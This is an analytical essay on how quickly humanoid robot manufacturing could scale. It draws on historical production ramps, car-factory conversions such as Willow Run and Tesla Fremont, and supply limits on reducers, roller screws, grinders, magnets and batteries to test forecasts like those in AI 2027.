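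A shell is a simple object, but its explosive filling and propellant charge were harder to supply than its steel body. The filling is usually TNT or a substitute, and the propellant fires the shell from the gun. Few plants make explosives or propellant, and both are dangerous to make, so a new plant needs special buildings and a lot of land around it. The United States had stopped producing TNT in 1986 and depended on imports, many of them from Poland, which has the European Union's only large TNT plant. The Army ordered a new American plant in November 2024 and expected it to be ready in 2028. In March 2024, the European Commission allocated nearly three-quarters of a €500 million ammunition program to propellant and explosives.

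### What separates fast ramps from slow ones

The next table puts these cases beside American aircraft, using the fastest three-year stretch where there are enough years of data.

| Product | Period | Yearly output at the start | Average annual multiplier | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles, China | 2013–2016 | 17,500 | 3.1 | 7 |
| BYD electric vehicles (sales) | 2020–2023 | 190,000 | 2.5 | 9 |
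| US military aircraft | 1940–1943 | 6,000 | 2.4 | 9 |
| Drones, Ukraine | 2023–2025 | 800,000 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Electric vehicles, China | 2020–2023 | 1.4 million | 1.9 | 13 |
| Shells, US and EU | After February 2022 | About 500,000 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Solar modules, China | 2020–2023 | 125 GW | 1.6 | 18 |

Production can grow faster from a small base, as the two rows for Chinese electric vehicles show. Humanoid production is still small, with forecasts for 2026 ranging from about 50,000 to 100,000 robots, similar to the 78,500 new energy vehicles China made in 2014. China took ten more years to pass 12 million vehicles a year, the rate that *AI 2027* has robots reaching within months. But the electric-car industry lost at least two of those years to weak demand, so a product that everyone wanted could have reached that rate sooner.

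Shell production grew more slowly than Ukrainian drone production, even though it started from a lower number and governments were desperate for both. The difference came from the supply of parts and materials. Drone makers could buy every part they needed from industries that were already huge, while shell makers needed two materials that hardly anyone else used and only a few plants could supply. Carmakers were in between, because they needed far more batteries than anyone had ever made, but their suppliers could expand nearly as fast as they did. Complexity can't explain the slow growth in shell production, since a shell has very few parts and an electric car has thousands.

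Simplicity matters more for who can make a product. Volunteers could assemble a drone at a kitchen table, so Ukraine's output grew before anyone had built a factory, and a new solar company could buy ready-made production lines. A company that wants to make humanoids capable of factory work can do neither. It would have to assemble dozens of precise joints per robot and depend on gearbox suppliers, many of them Chinese companies that are now expanding as aggressively as the solar firms did.

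## How long does it take to convert a car factory or build a new one?

A company that wanted to make millions of humanoids could take over car factories, as in *AI 2027*, or build its own. Todd based his estimate of a billion robots a year on converting car factories. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kg each they weigh 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so the same weight of material would make almost 1.7 billion of them. Todd assumed that converted factories would be half as efficient as they were at making cars, which brings the total down to about 840 million.

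That is about nine robots for every car. *AI 2027* assumes one robot per car, so the two estimates of what a converted factory could produce differ by a factor of about nine.

### Nine robots per car, or one?

Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Much of a car's weight is pressed steel, glass, rubber and seats, whereas a humanoid robot has far more joints, each with a motor, a gearbox, bearings and sensors that have to fit together precisely.

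Readers raised versions of this objection in the LessWrong discussion of Todd's post, *Once robots can do physical jobs*. One thought the estimate needed a large adjustment because a humanoid has more motors and joints than a car. Another expected robots to need more machine time because their parts are densely packed. A third suggested assuming that robots take twice as much processing per kilogram as cars, because some materials would take about the same work in both and a small share might take ten times as much in a robot.

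Todd accepted the factor of two and said he should have included it. He added that lighter parts are apparently easier to handle and that some of the robots would not be humanoids.

The reader who brought up the number of motors and joints also pointed out that people would still want cars, and would want them more as they became scarce. Todd replied that converting half of the factories would still give half a billion robots a year, and that halving the total hardly matters in an order-of-magnitude estimate. Neither correction alone changes his conclusion, but together they cut the total to a quarter. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

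| Assumption | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Same total weight as today's cars | 1.7 billion |
| Factories half as efficient (Todd's estimate) | 840 million |
| Half of the factories keep making cars | 420 million |
| Each kilogram takes twice the processing | 210 million |

Estimating from floor space gives a much lower figure. Denain and Rivière estimate that a car factory makes about 0.1 cars a year per square foot, almost the same as their 0.09 for humanoids. At those rates, a plant that makes 200,000 cars a year would make about 180,000 humanoids. All the world's car plants would make about 80 million a year, and half of them would make 40 million, a fifth of the lowest figure in the table. The humanoid estimate comes from one small American factory, but unlike Todd's weight calculation, it reflects how much room a company thinks it needs to assemble robots.

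Both methods also overlook that a car plant mostly assembles parts that other companies make. A commenter on Todd's site described large car factories, such as Volkswagen's in Wolfsburg, as surrounded by smaller factories that supply motors, pumps, seats and gauges. Those suppliers make up much of the industrial capacity that Todd's 135 billion kg represents. A company that converted only the assembly plant would still have to find someone to make the robot's joints, which a seat factory could not easily do. One LessWrong reader doubted that carmakers' suppliers would adapt quickly, recalling that Elon Musk had once struggled to get manufacturers to make car doors in an unusual shape.

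The commenter on Todd's site expected a robot with 240 degrees of freedom (separate ways for its parts to move) to take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. Machines with many precise joints were still built by hand, and each robot would need its own calibration. This forecast now looks too pessimistic, since AgiBot made about 10,000 humanoids in six months, but the robots that companies make in large numbers today are much simpler than the one the commenter had in mind.

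Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the gap between cars and humanoids was fairly small. Both contain batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, neither needs a clean room, and humanoids don't need the giant presses that Tesla uses to cast car bodies. This is a good argument that carmakers could learn to build robots, but a weaker one that they could do it with the machines they already have.

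### What carmakers converted in 1942

American carmakers stopped making civilian vehicles within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, according to a research guide from EBSCO. By mid-1942 they were producing trucks, tanks and aircraft parts. Time magazine reported that after six months at war the industry had $14 billion of military orders, worth as much as 15 million cars and trucks, or three years of peacetime production. It had agreed to make three-quarters of the country's aircraft engines and 40% of its tanks.

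Some plants changed over very quickly. A Hudson Motor Car Company plant was making aircraft parts 29 days after workers moved the car equipment out, according to the caption of a wartime photograph, Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production*. Many of the machines Hudson moved in had also made cars and had been adapted by the company's engineers, according to the library's record.

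The 29-day figure comes from company publicity, which gives the time to the first parts but not the number of parts the plant made. Hudson had worked on military contracts long before it stopped making cars, so it probably already had the designs and some trained workers.

*CONVERSION for WAR* (Geschelin, 1942), an engineering paper, describes carmakers converting their plants with virtually no new machine tools. Its figures help explain why the existing tools would produce less than before. A connecting rod for the Allison aircraft engine took 93 operations, compared with 25 for a Cadillac car engine. A crankshaft took 80 instead of 62, and the Allison's cylinder block had 17 pieces, while the Cadillac's had one.

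If every operation took the same time, machines that had made 1,000 Cadillac connecting rods a day would make only about 270 for the Allison aircraft engine, and machines that had made 1,000 crankshafts would make 775. The work per part therefore rose by a factor of 3.7 for connecting rods and 1.3 for crankshafts. The factor of two that Todd accepted lies between these, but it may be too low for robots, because an aircraft engine is more like a car engine than a robot's wrist is like any car part.

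Geschelin's description can't apply to the whole industry, because carmakers also ran large new factories. Thorpe's table of wartime plants in *The American Warfare State* lists the Buick, Dodge and Studebaker plants in Chicago as new construction rather than existing car plants. The Dodge plant made most of the engines for the B-29 bomber, in a main building that covered 82 acres, about 3.6 million square feet. Carmakers seem to have reused existing floor space and machines mainly for parts, vehicles and smaller engines, and to have needed new buildings for complete bombers and the largest engines.

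American carmakers could have started converting to war production sooner. In March 1942, General Motors' president, C. E. Wilson, and Walter Reuther of the car workers' union debated at a press lunch whether the industry had converted as fast as it could, according to the newspaper report in *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942). Reuther had proposed in 1940 that carmakers use their idle capacity to build fighter planes, but they kept making cars through 1941, while cars were selling well. Part of the delay was therefore commercial, and a government or a very profitable robot business might avoid that part.

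The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes the provision of aircraft factories as virtually complete less than a year after America entered the war. Yet monthly aircraft output kept rising until March 1944. Companies that had buildings and machines still had to get them working at full speed.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is the most famous example of this second delay. It was built new, although people often describe it as a car-industry conversion. The government owned the 3.5-million-square-foot plant, and Ford ran it, using car-production methods to make the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by another company, Consolidated.

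Ford broke ground at the site in April 1941, though some accounts date the start of construction to 1940. Ford originally planned to make parts for Consolidated and Douglas to assemble into bombers elsewhere. Assembling them at a distance proved awkward, and by October 1941 Ford had permission to build complete planes. The first one came off the line in September 1942, about 17 months after the groundbreaking. Ford had promised a bomber an hour, and it reached roughly that rate in the spring of 1944, a year and a half after the first plane.

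Willow Run made only 56 bombers in 1942. By the end of that year, Consolidated's older San Diego plant had built 1,299. Spending the money in San Diego would have been a better way to get bombers in 1942, but Willow Run could eventually make far more.

Ford struggled partly because it tried to build a bomber like a car. It shaped parts with hard steel dies, which save a lot of labor when a factory makes thousands of identical pieces. But the military kept changing the design, and a change could mean making new dies. Ford also had trouble keeping workers at the plant, which employed about 42,500 people at its peak. It was far from where most Detroit workers lived and there was little housing nearby, so many of the people Ford hired soon left.

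A humanoid maker that installs a highly automated line too early could have the same trouble with its tooling. Tesla has said that the design of Optimus and its manufacturing process may both still change, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

### Louisville and Fremont

Modern carmakers refit their plants fairly often. Denain and Rivière estimate that completely retooling an American assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Their example is Ford's 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which they say switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. This is a smaller change than converting a car plant to make robots.

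Tesla's conversion of part of its Fremont plant is closer to what the scenarios describe. Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026, Lambert reports. It moved workers and engineers from those lines to Optimus, along with dozens more from the Model Y. By the time of its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), Tesla had removed the old lines and was installing the first robot lines. It announced on October 21 that robot production had started, less than six months after Model S and Model X production ended.

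Tesla was making several hundred robots a week in August, but managers were still working toward a continuous automated line, so workers were probably doing much of the assembly by hand. According to Lambert's summary of The Information's report, parts were misaligned on the assembly line, the robots' hands were fragile, and some suppliers' quality fell at higher volumes.

The refit took about as long as Denain and Rivière would expect, but the line is far from full output. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of the line by late October. Musk still expected the ramp to take at least another year. In December he said that large-scale production could begin around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). That would be 17 to 20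 months after the last car, and the refit took less than six of those months.

Musk's dates for Optimus have slipped before. He once hoped for low-volume production in 2025 and high-volume production in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He attributes slow starts to output following an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. He argues that a ramp is slower the more new parts and production steps it involves, so he expected early production of Optimus to be "agonizingly slow." 易 reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that output depends on the weakest supplier.

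A slow start greatly reduces how many robots a plant makes in its first year. Suppose Tesla raises its output from 400 a week to 20,000 a week over 12 months, growing by the same percentage each week. It would make about 260,000 robots in that time, roughly a quarter of the line's stated capacity, and more than half of them would come in the last three months.

In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo imagined a superintelligence drawing up a six-month plan to refit existing factories to make about a million robots a year. Tesla, with ordinary engineers, took about six months to clear its old lines and start production on the new one. Kokotajlo's guess is more ambitious because it has the factories running at full speed by the end of the six months.

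Tesla's plan for Fremont is also evidence on whether a converted plant could make one robot per car or nine. In the year to March 2026, Tesla made about 50,500 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y, including some Cybertrucks built in Texas. It now plans to make a million robots a year in the space that the Model S and Model X used, which is at least 20 robots for every car it had been making there. The car lines were probably running well below capacity, so comparing the planned robot output with their full capacity would give a lower ratio, though still well above one.

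At Denain and Rivière's density, a million robots a year would need about 11 million square feet, twice the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Tesla must therefore be planning much denser production than other humanoid makers have. If the Fremont line reaches its stated capacity, nine robots per car will look reasonable. Its current output of several hundred robots a week is too low to show that even one per car is possible.

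### New-build factories

Denain and Rivière consider a new factory's production line more important than its building. To set up the line, the company has to install precision equipment, test that it works to specification, develop the production process and train people to run it. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a humanoid robot factory in China would take about 6 to 9 months if demand is huge and money is not a constraint, although Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes at least two years.

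Conversion therefore matters mostly in the West, where it could save a year or more. In China, a company can build a new factory designed for robots in about the time it takes to refit an old one. Since Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoids, the car factories central to Todd's estimate and *AI 2027* may matter less than they seem. Most of the early expansion could happen in new buildings close to Chinese parts suppliers.

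At the end of March 2026, the site of Tesla's planned Optimus factory in Texas was cleared ground. By September 20, drone footage showed most of the main steel frame in place and concrete going into several floors, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026). The fastest Chinese projects would have been close to starting production after the same six months. Tesla plans for the factory to eventually make 10 million robots a year. If it were as large as Tesla's existing Texas plant, it would have to make about 1.8 robots per square foot a year, 20 times Denain and Rivière's figure.

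How quickly a new factory ramps up depends on how familiar the product is. Tesla's Shanghai plant was making cars at a rate of more than 3,000 a week by the end of 2019, a few months after trial production began. But it was making the Model 3, which Tesla had already spent two difficult years learning to mass-produce in California. The plant took until about 2023, with several expansions, to reach its present capacity of over 950,000 cars a year.

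The table compares how long each case took, measured from when the plant stopped making its old product for conversions and from the start of construction for new factories.

| Factory | Type | Time to first unit | Further time to full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson aircraft parts, 1942 | Conversion | 29 days | Unknown |
| Willow Run bombers, 1941–1944 | New-build | About 17 months | About 18 months |
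| Ford Louisville electric vehicles | Conversion | 8–10 months | Unknown |
| Tesla Fremont robots, 2026 | Conversion | Less than 6 months | At least a year (Musk's estimate) |
| Tesla Shanghai cars, 2019 | New-build | 8 months | A few months for the first stage |

Fremont and Willow Run are better guides to the first large humanoid factories, because neither company had mass-produced its product before. Shanghai is a better guide to later ones, because once one factory can reliably make a good humanoid, its owner could copy the line, and the copies might reach full output in months. A government or investor in a hurry might want to build several factories before the first is working properly, but any mistake in the design would then be repeated in all of them.

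### Floor space for 10 million robots a year

Ten million humanoids a year is about 600 times the 2025 output and a little less than the rate *AI 2027* reaches at the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière estimate the floor space it would take from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' factory. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume the target is somewhat too high and use 60% of it:

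6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot

10 million robots ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

The estimate is equivalent to about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant. Its main weakness is that RoboFab was making at most 500 robots a year. At that output per square foot, making 10 million robots a year would take 1.4 billion square feet. Low demand may explain much of the gap, but RoboFab has not shown that it could make 6,000 robots a year.

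A newer factory, UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, China, began producing industrial humanoids on September 12, 2026, and covers 14,000 square meters (about 151,000 square feet), according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Its stated capacity is just over 10,000 robots a year, or 0.066 per square foot. Reducing that by 40%, as Denain and Rivière do for RoboFab, gives 0.04 per square foot, less than half their figure.

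UBTECH could make more robots in the same building by running the line for more hours. At one robot every ten minutes, the line would make 10,000 in about 1,670 hours, which is less than a year of single eight-hour shifts. If it ran every hour of the year, it would make about 52,600. No factory runs without stopping, and UBTECH would need five times as many parts, but a company with unlimited demand would add shifts.

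| Basis for the estimate | Robots per square foot per year | Floor space for 10 million a year (million square feet) | Plants the size of Tesla's in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFab, at 500 robots a year | 0.007 | 1,400 | 250 |
| Liuzhou, 60% of stated capacity | 0.04 | 250 | 46 |
| Liuzhou, stated capacity | 0.066 | 150 | 27 |
| RoboFab, 60% of target | 0.09 | 110 | 20 |
| Liuzhou, running without a stop | 0.35 | 29 | 5 |

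The Liuzhou figures are also plans. TechRadar's *China's UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* cites 10,000 robots a year in its headline, but UBTECH sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. It would have to sell them at more than five times that rate to keep the new plant busy on one shift.

By all of these estimates except the RoboFab row based on actual output, the world's car plants have enough floor space to assemble 10 million robots a year. Assuming 0.1 cars per square foot, the plants have about 900 million square feet, and Denain and Rivière's 110 million is about an eighth of that. Todd's billion robots a year would need about 11 billion square feet, 12 times the space in all the car plants. Even at Liuzhou's nonstop rate, a billion robots a year would need about 2.9 billion square feet, over three times the existing space. These figures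 cover only assembly, and the factories that make the parts would need more space.

### Workers

Denain and Rivière estimate that building one Tesla-sized factory takes about 2,000 people, so building 20 at once would take 40,000. They expect running the factories to take another 40,000 to 120,000. The lower figure is based on battery plants, which take about as many people to run as to build, and the higher one on car plants, which take two to three times as many to run.

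The factories could need many more workers if they were staffed like RoboFab. Agility plans to employ 500 people there, and the same ratio of staff to floor space would mean about 790,000 workers for 110 million square feet. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing would put the total above the car-plant range, but point out that a small factory lacks economies of scale. Even so, 790,000 is more than six times their highest figure. Willow Run had even more workers per square foot, and at its staffing level the factories would employ about 1.3 million.

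If each person works 2,000 hours a year, 120,000 workers making 10 million robots a year would spend 24 hours on each one, compared with about 160 hours at RoboFab's ratio. If labor per robot fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, as it did in wartime aircraft plants, it would drop from 160 hours to 24 after eight or nine doublings, for example from 6,000 robots to about 2 million. Denain and Rivière's range is therefore plausible for factories that have already made millions of robots, but too low for the start of the ramp-up.

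Even 790,000 workers would be far fewer than the 2.1 million in the American aircraft industry at its wartime peak. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and Denain and Rivière expect companies to train people during the year or so that construction takes. A converted car plant also has workers who already know how to run an assembly line.

Engineers who can set up a production line and find out why it keeps stopping would be harder to hire, especially if 20 factories wanted them in the same year. At Liuzhou, UBTECH and Siemens tried to leave engineers fewer problems to fix on the factory floor by simulating the whole workshop on a computer, including its workstations, shelves and transport vehicles.

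## Which parts, materials and machine tools would run short first?

Denain and Rivière compared world production of the main robot parts with the number each humanoid needs, and found that high-precision reducers, the gearboxes at a robot's joints, come closest to limiting production. Existing factories make enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Building the 12 million humanoids a year in *AI 2027* would take 24 times the present supply of the scarcest types of reducer.

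### Calculating a component ceiling

The component ceiling, the most robots a year that the present supply of one part could support, is a simple division:

component ceiling = parts made each year ÷ parts in each robot

The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. They estimate that factories make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the two ceilings happen to be the same:

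3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The type of reducer that can supply the fewest robots limits production, because every robot needs all its joints. If suppliers doubled only their output of planetary reducers, humanoid makers could build no more robots than before. If suppliers doubled their output of both types, the limit would rise to 1 million robots a year, set by the supply of strain wave gears, the third type of reducer. Factories make about 12 million strain wave gears a year, so a limit of 1 million robots implies 12 in each.

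The table shows Denain and Rivière's ceilings and how much the supply of each part would have to grow to reach two of the scenarios' targets. An encoder measures a joint's position, a torque sensor measures twisting force, and the screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push or pull.

| Part | Humanoid ceiling (robots a year) | Growth needed for 12 million | Growth needed for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
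| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24x | 2,000x |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24x | 2,000x |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 12x | 1,000x |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 9.6x | 800x |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 9.6x | 800x |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 8x | 670x |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million each | 4.8x | 400x |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3.2x | 270x |
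| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.6x | 220x |

At 1 million humanoids a year, only production of planetary and cycloidal reducers would have to grow. Denain and Rivière think their production figures for screws, torque sensors, encoders and motors are probably too low, because companies publish little about how many they make. Those parts may therefore be less scarce than the table suggests.

Many other parts are cheap and plentiful. Factories make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1% of them. But a billion humanoids could need nearly all of them, so at Todd's scale even these parts would require new factories.

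### How reducers work and who makes them

In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear, which drives several gears around it inside a toothed ring. The frame that holds the surrounding gears turns more slowly than the motor and with more force. Humanoid makers use this type in load-bearing joints such as the thighs.

A cycloidal reducer has an off-center shaft that makes a lobed disc wobble inside a ring of pins, and the disc turns slowly as it wobbles. Many pins share the load, so the gear withstands shocks well. It is common in robot elbows.

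A strain wave gear, or harmonic drive, contains a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth around the outside. An oval plug called the wave generator spins inside the cup and presses it against a rigid ring, which usually has two more teeth than the cup. Each full turn of the plug moves the cup by only two teeth. These gears fit into tight spaces such as a robot's wrists and fingers.

All three need very accurate teeth. EMAG's *Humanoid Robots are Moving Fast*, a machine maker's brochure, lists equipment for turning a planetary gear's blank, cutting its teeth and then grinding them. Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese company best known for strain wave gears, makes them by repeatedly machining and measuring them, according to *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements carried out*, an interview published by Japan's space agency, JAXA.

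A few companies dominate the market for robot gears. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* (2026), a trade guide, puts the Japanese company Nabtesco's share of the cycloidal reducer market at 65% and Harmonic Drive Systems' share of the strain wave gear market at 50%. Chinese makers have another 42% of the strain wave market. The largest of them is Leaderdrive, which supplies AgiBot and UBTECH. Its profile for the World Robot Conference gives a capacity of more than 1 million gears a year and a 60% share of the Chinese market. J.P. Morgan puts that share at 30–40%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Leaderdrive harmonic reducers surge as humanoid demand lifts shares*.

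China's position has probably improved quickly. In February 2025, Cheung told a US congressional commission that China still relied on foreign suppliers for some robot parts, including strain wave gears, torque sensors and advanced AI chips (*Made in China 2025*).

### How quickly reducer makers have expanded

In *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, the consultancy McKinsey expects strain wave gears to be harder to scale up than electronics, because makers need special tooling and measuring equipment and customers test new gears for a long time before approving them.

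Two Japanese expansions show how much the time needed to add capacity can vary. Harmonic Drive's *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (October 2021) announced a plan to raise capacity from 150,000 to 220,000 strain wave gears a month by August 2022, a 47% increase in ten months. The company had finished the building in 2019 in anticipation of demand, so it only had to buy and install equipment, for about 6.5 billion yen.

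Nabtesco planned to build a plant on an empty site in Hamamatsu for about 47 billion yen and double its capacity to 2 million gears a year by 2026, according to Seisanzai Japan's *Nabtesco to build new reducer plant* (2022). Construction of the building alone was due to take about a year. A more recent article, *Precision gears in mass customisation*, gives 2030 as the date for the same doubling. The delay shows that an announced capacity and date are weak evidence of future supply. It doesn't prove that cycloidal reducers take eight years to scale up, because Nabtesco may have slowed down for lack of orders.

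Money would be a small obstacle in a rush to build humanoids. Building 12 million a year, with 12 strain wave gears each, would take 144 million gears a year, about 170 times the capacity that Harmonic Drive Systems added in 2022. At the same cost per gear as that expansion, the equipment would cost about $12 billion at the company's exchange rate. The companies in *AI 2027* could easily pay that, but they would still need someone to build the machines and people who knew how to run them.

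### How many strain wave gears does the world make?

Denain and Rivière's figure of 12 million strain wave gears a year may be much too high. The *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026*, sold by the market research vendor MarketPublishers, puts 2024 production at about 2 million. At 12 gears per robot, that would be enough for only 167,000 humanoids, a third of the overall ceiling.

The companies' own figures fall between the two. Harmonic Drive Systems has been able to make about 2.6 million gears a year since its expansion. If that is half of the world total, as its market share suggests, the world could make about 5.3 million a year.

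| Basis for the estimate | Strain wave gears a year | Humanoid ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MarketPublishers, 2024 production | 2 million | 167,000 |
| Harmonic Drive's capacity, doubled | 5.3 million | 440,000 |
| Denain and Rivière | 12 million | 1 million |

None of these figures is a proper count. Factories rarely run at full capacity, so production of 2 million gears and capacity for 5.3 million could both be right. The market share may also refer to revenue rather than units. If so, the true total would be higher than 5.3 million, because Harmonic Drive's gears cost more than Chinese ones and half of world revenue would be less than half of the gears.

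If either of the lower figures is right, strain wave gears would limit production before planetary or cycloidal gears did. That would fit McKinsey's view that strain wave gears are more exposed to shortages than cycloidal gears, which have more industrial uses and are easier to make in quantity. On Denain and Rivière's figures, however, cycloidal gears are scarcer than strain wave gears.

The supply of parts isn't limiting humanoid production yet. Even on an optimistic forecast, humanoid makers would soon use only about 40% of the world's capacity for strain wave gears, according to calypsoresearch in *Humanoid Robotics*, an investment newsletter. Calypsoresearch expects parts to limit production later, once robot makers have built more assembly capacity.

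### Planetary roller screws

Some robot joints use linear drives, which push or pull in a straight line. According to the German grinding-machine maker Junker, robot makers may use linear drives in fingers, arms and legs, and rotary drives in hips and shoulders.

A planetary roller screw has several threaded rollers between a threaded shaft and a nut. When a motor turns the shaft, the nut moves along it. An ordinary ball screw does the same job with steel balls, but rollers touch the threads over a larger area. This makes roller screws stiffer, longer-lasting and able to carry much heavier loads, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*. They are harder to make than ball screws because the shaft, the nut and every roller need precise matching threads.

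McKinsey considers roller screws an even more acute risk than strain wave gears. Few companies make them, including Sweden's SKF, delivery is slow, and there are few substitutes. Yet by Denain and Rivière's figures, the world makes enough roller screws for 1.5 million humanoids a year, three times as many as the supply of reducers allows.

The two views are easier to reconcile if most existing roller screws are the wrong size or grade for robots. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* counts only screws made for humanoids, about 15,700 in 2025, with capacity for about 19,000. That is roughly one screw for each humanoid made that year. A robot that relies on roller screws needs several, so most of the humanoids must have had none. Small robots for entertainment and research can apparently do without them, but a maker of strong factory robots would have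 to persuade suppliers of industrial screws to retool.

Cables raise a similar problem. The world makes about 30 million tons of wiring a year, so Denain and Rivière don't consider wiring supply a constraint. But Humanoid.guide lists cables as a production bottleneck at Tesla and at the American robot maker Figure AI, because a cable inside a robot's joint has to survive more than 10 million bends. Few factories can make cables to that standard, so total wiring tonnage is a poor guide to their supply.

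### Grinders and other machine tools

Suppliers need more machine tools to make more reducers and screws. American aircraft manufacturers ran short of machine tools in 1940, but today the machine tool industry as a whole has plenty of spare capacity.

China made a record €30 billion or so of machine tools in 2025, according to *German machine tool industry leveling off, China further dominating production*, from VDW, the German machine tool builders' association. That was 37% of the world total, so the world total was about €81 billion. Germany made 12% and Japan 10%. Japan's output grew 9% that year, to 982.6 billion yen, according to Seisanzai Japan (2026).

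German machine tool factories made 35% less in 2025 than at their 2018–2019 peak, after adjusting for inflation, according to VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026). VDW reported in February 2026 that capacity use averaged only 76%. Running at 95% would raise output by a quarter without any new buildings, but the factories have been cutting staff and would have to rehire some. VDW also describes overcapacity, falling prices and short delivery times in China.

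Electric cars have also freed some machining capacity, because they need fewer machined parts than petrol cars. Carmakers and their suppliers bought almost half of Germany's machine tools in the mid-2010s and about 23% in 2025. Some machines that once made engine and transmission parts could probably make planetary gears.

Precision grinders are a much smaller business. One of China's largest makers, Shanghai Machine Tool Works (2024), has 560 employees and can build more than 1,600 grinding machines a year. It has about 30% of the Chinese market, so if it sells most of its machines at home, China buys roughly 5,000 a year. Makers of thread grinders are smaller still. The trade magazine Gear Technology called orders for just over 25 machines an export surge for the American maker Drake.

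Humanoid.guide expects thread grinding to limit the supply of robot parts until 2027 or 2028, and gives lead times of 14 months for grinders. With waits that long, a company could build an assembly plant in China before its suppliers received their grinders, much as solar companies built module lines faster than chemical companies built polysilicon plants.

The number of grinders a large ramp-up would need is very uncertain. According to Humanoid.guide, a precision grinder makes six to eight wave generators a day. Building 12 million humanoids a year, each with 12 strain wave gears, would require 144 million wave generators. At seven a day per machine, that would take about 56,000 grinders, more than China buys in ten years.

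That figure is hard to reconcile with what Harmonic Drive Systems spent in 2022. The company added capacity for about 2,300 gears a day. At seven gears per grinder per day, it would have needed about 330 grinders for the wave generators alone. Spending its whole budget on them would have allowed about $210,000 per grinder and left nothing for cutting the teeth or inspecting the gears. The rate of six to eight a day probably comes from a slow, small-scale process.

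Grinders can work far faster on some parts. Drake's machine grinds the internal thread of a truck's steering nut in about two minutes. If a machine could finish a wave generator in the same time, about 550 machines running nonstop could grind enough for 12 million humanoids a year. But a wave generator has a different shape and no thread, so the number needed could be almost anywhere between 550 and 56,000. Existing grinder makers could supply 550 machines within months, but they would have to expand their own factories before they could supply 56,000.

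### Magnets, batteries and onboard computers

Humanoids also need some materials and electronics that other industries already use in very large quantities. The next table shows how much they would need at three production rates. It assumes that each robot has 3 kg of rare-earth magnets and a 2 kWh battery, with about 0.1 kg of lithium per kWh. These are rough assumptions, and a large factory robot could need twice the magnets and battery capacity. For chips, the table counts one main computer and 35 microcontrollers per robot, using the middle of Humanoid.guide's range of 30 to 40 microcontrollers.

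| Input | 1 million robots a year | 12 million a year | 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | 3,000 tonnes | 36,000 tonnes | 3 million tonnes |
| Battery capacity | 2 million kWh | 24 million kWh | 2 billion kWh |
| Lithium | 200 tonnes | 2,400 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes |
| Main computers | 1 million | 12 million | 1 billion |
| Microcontrollers | 35 million | 420 million | 35 billion |

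Compact, powerful motors need strong permanent magnets, usually made from neodymium, iron and boron. If the world makes roughly 250,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, a million robots would use about 1% of annual output and 12 million would use 14%. A billion would use 12 times annual output, and mining companies would have to open many new mines, which usually takes years.

China's control of the rare-earth magnet supply matters sooner than the size of that supply. McKinsey reports that China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its magnet processing and refining. In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and Musk has said that magnet supply affected production of Optimus. The licenses don't restrict Chinese factories, which already make nearly all of the world's humanoids, but they could badly delay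 an American ramp-up like the one in *AI 2027*, where the two countries are rivals.

Batteries are less of a problem. Denain and Rivière put world production at about 2 billion kWh a year, so 12 million robots would use about 1% of it. A billion robots would use a full year's production and as much lithium as all of today's batteries contain.

Running robots around the clock would increase demand for batteries. Humanoid.guide gives a running time of two to four hours on one charge, so a robot that swaps its battery and keeps working needs at least two packs. UBTECH already sells a robot that changes its own battery. When a robot moves suddenly, its cells must release energy several times faster than a car's, so some existing production lines for car batteries would need changes.

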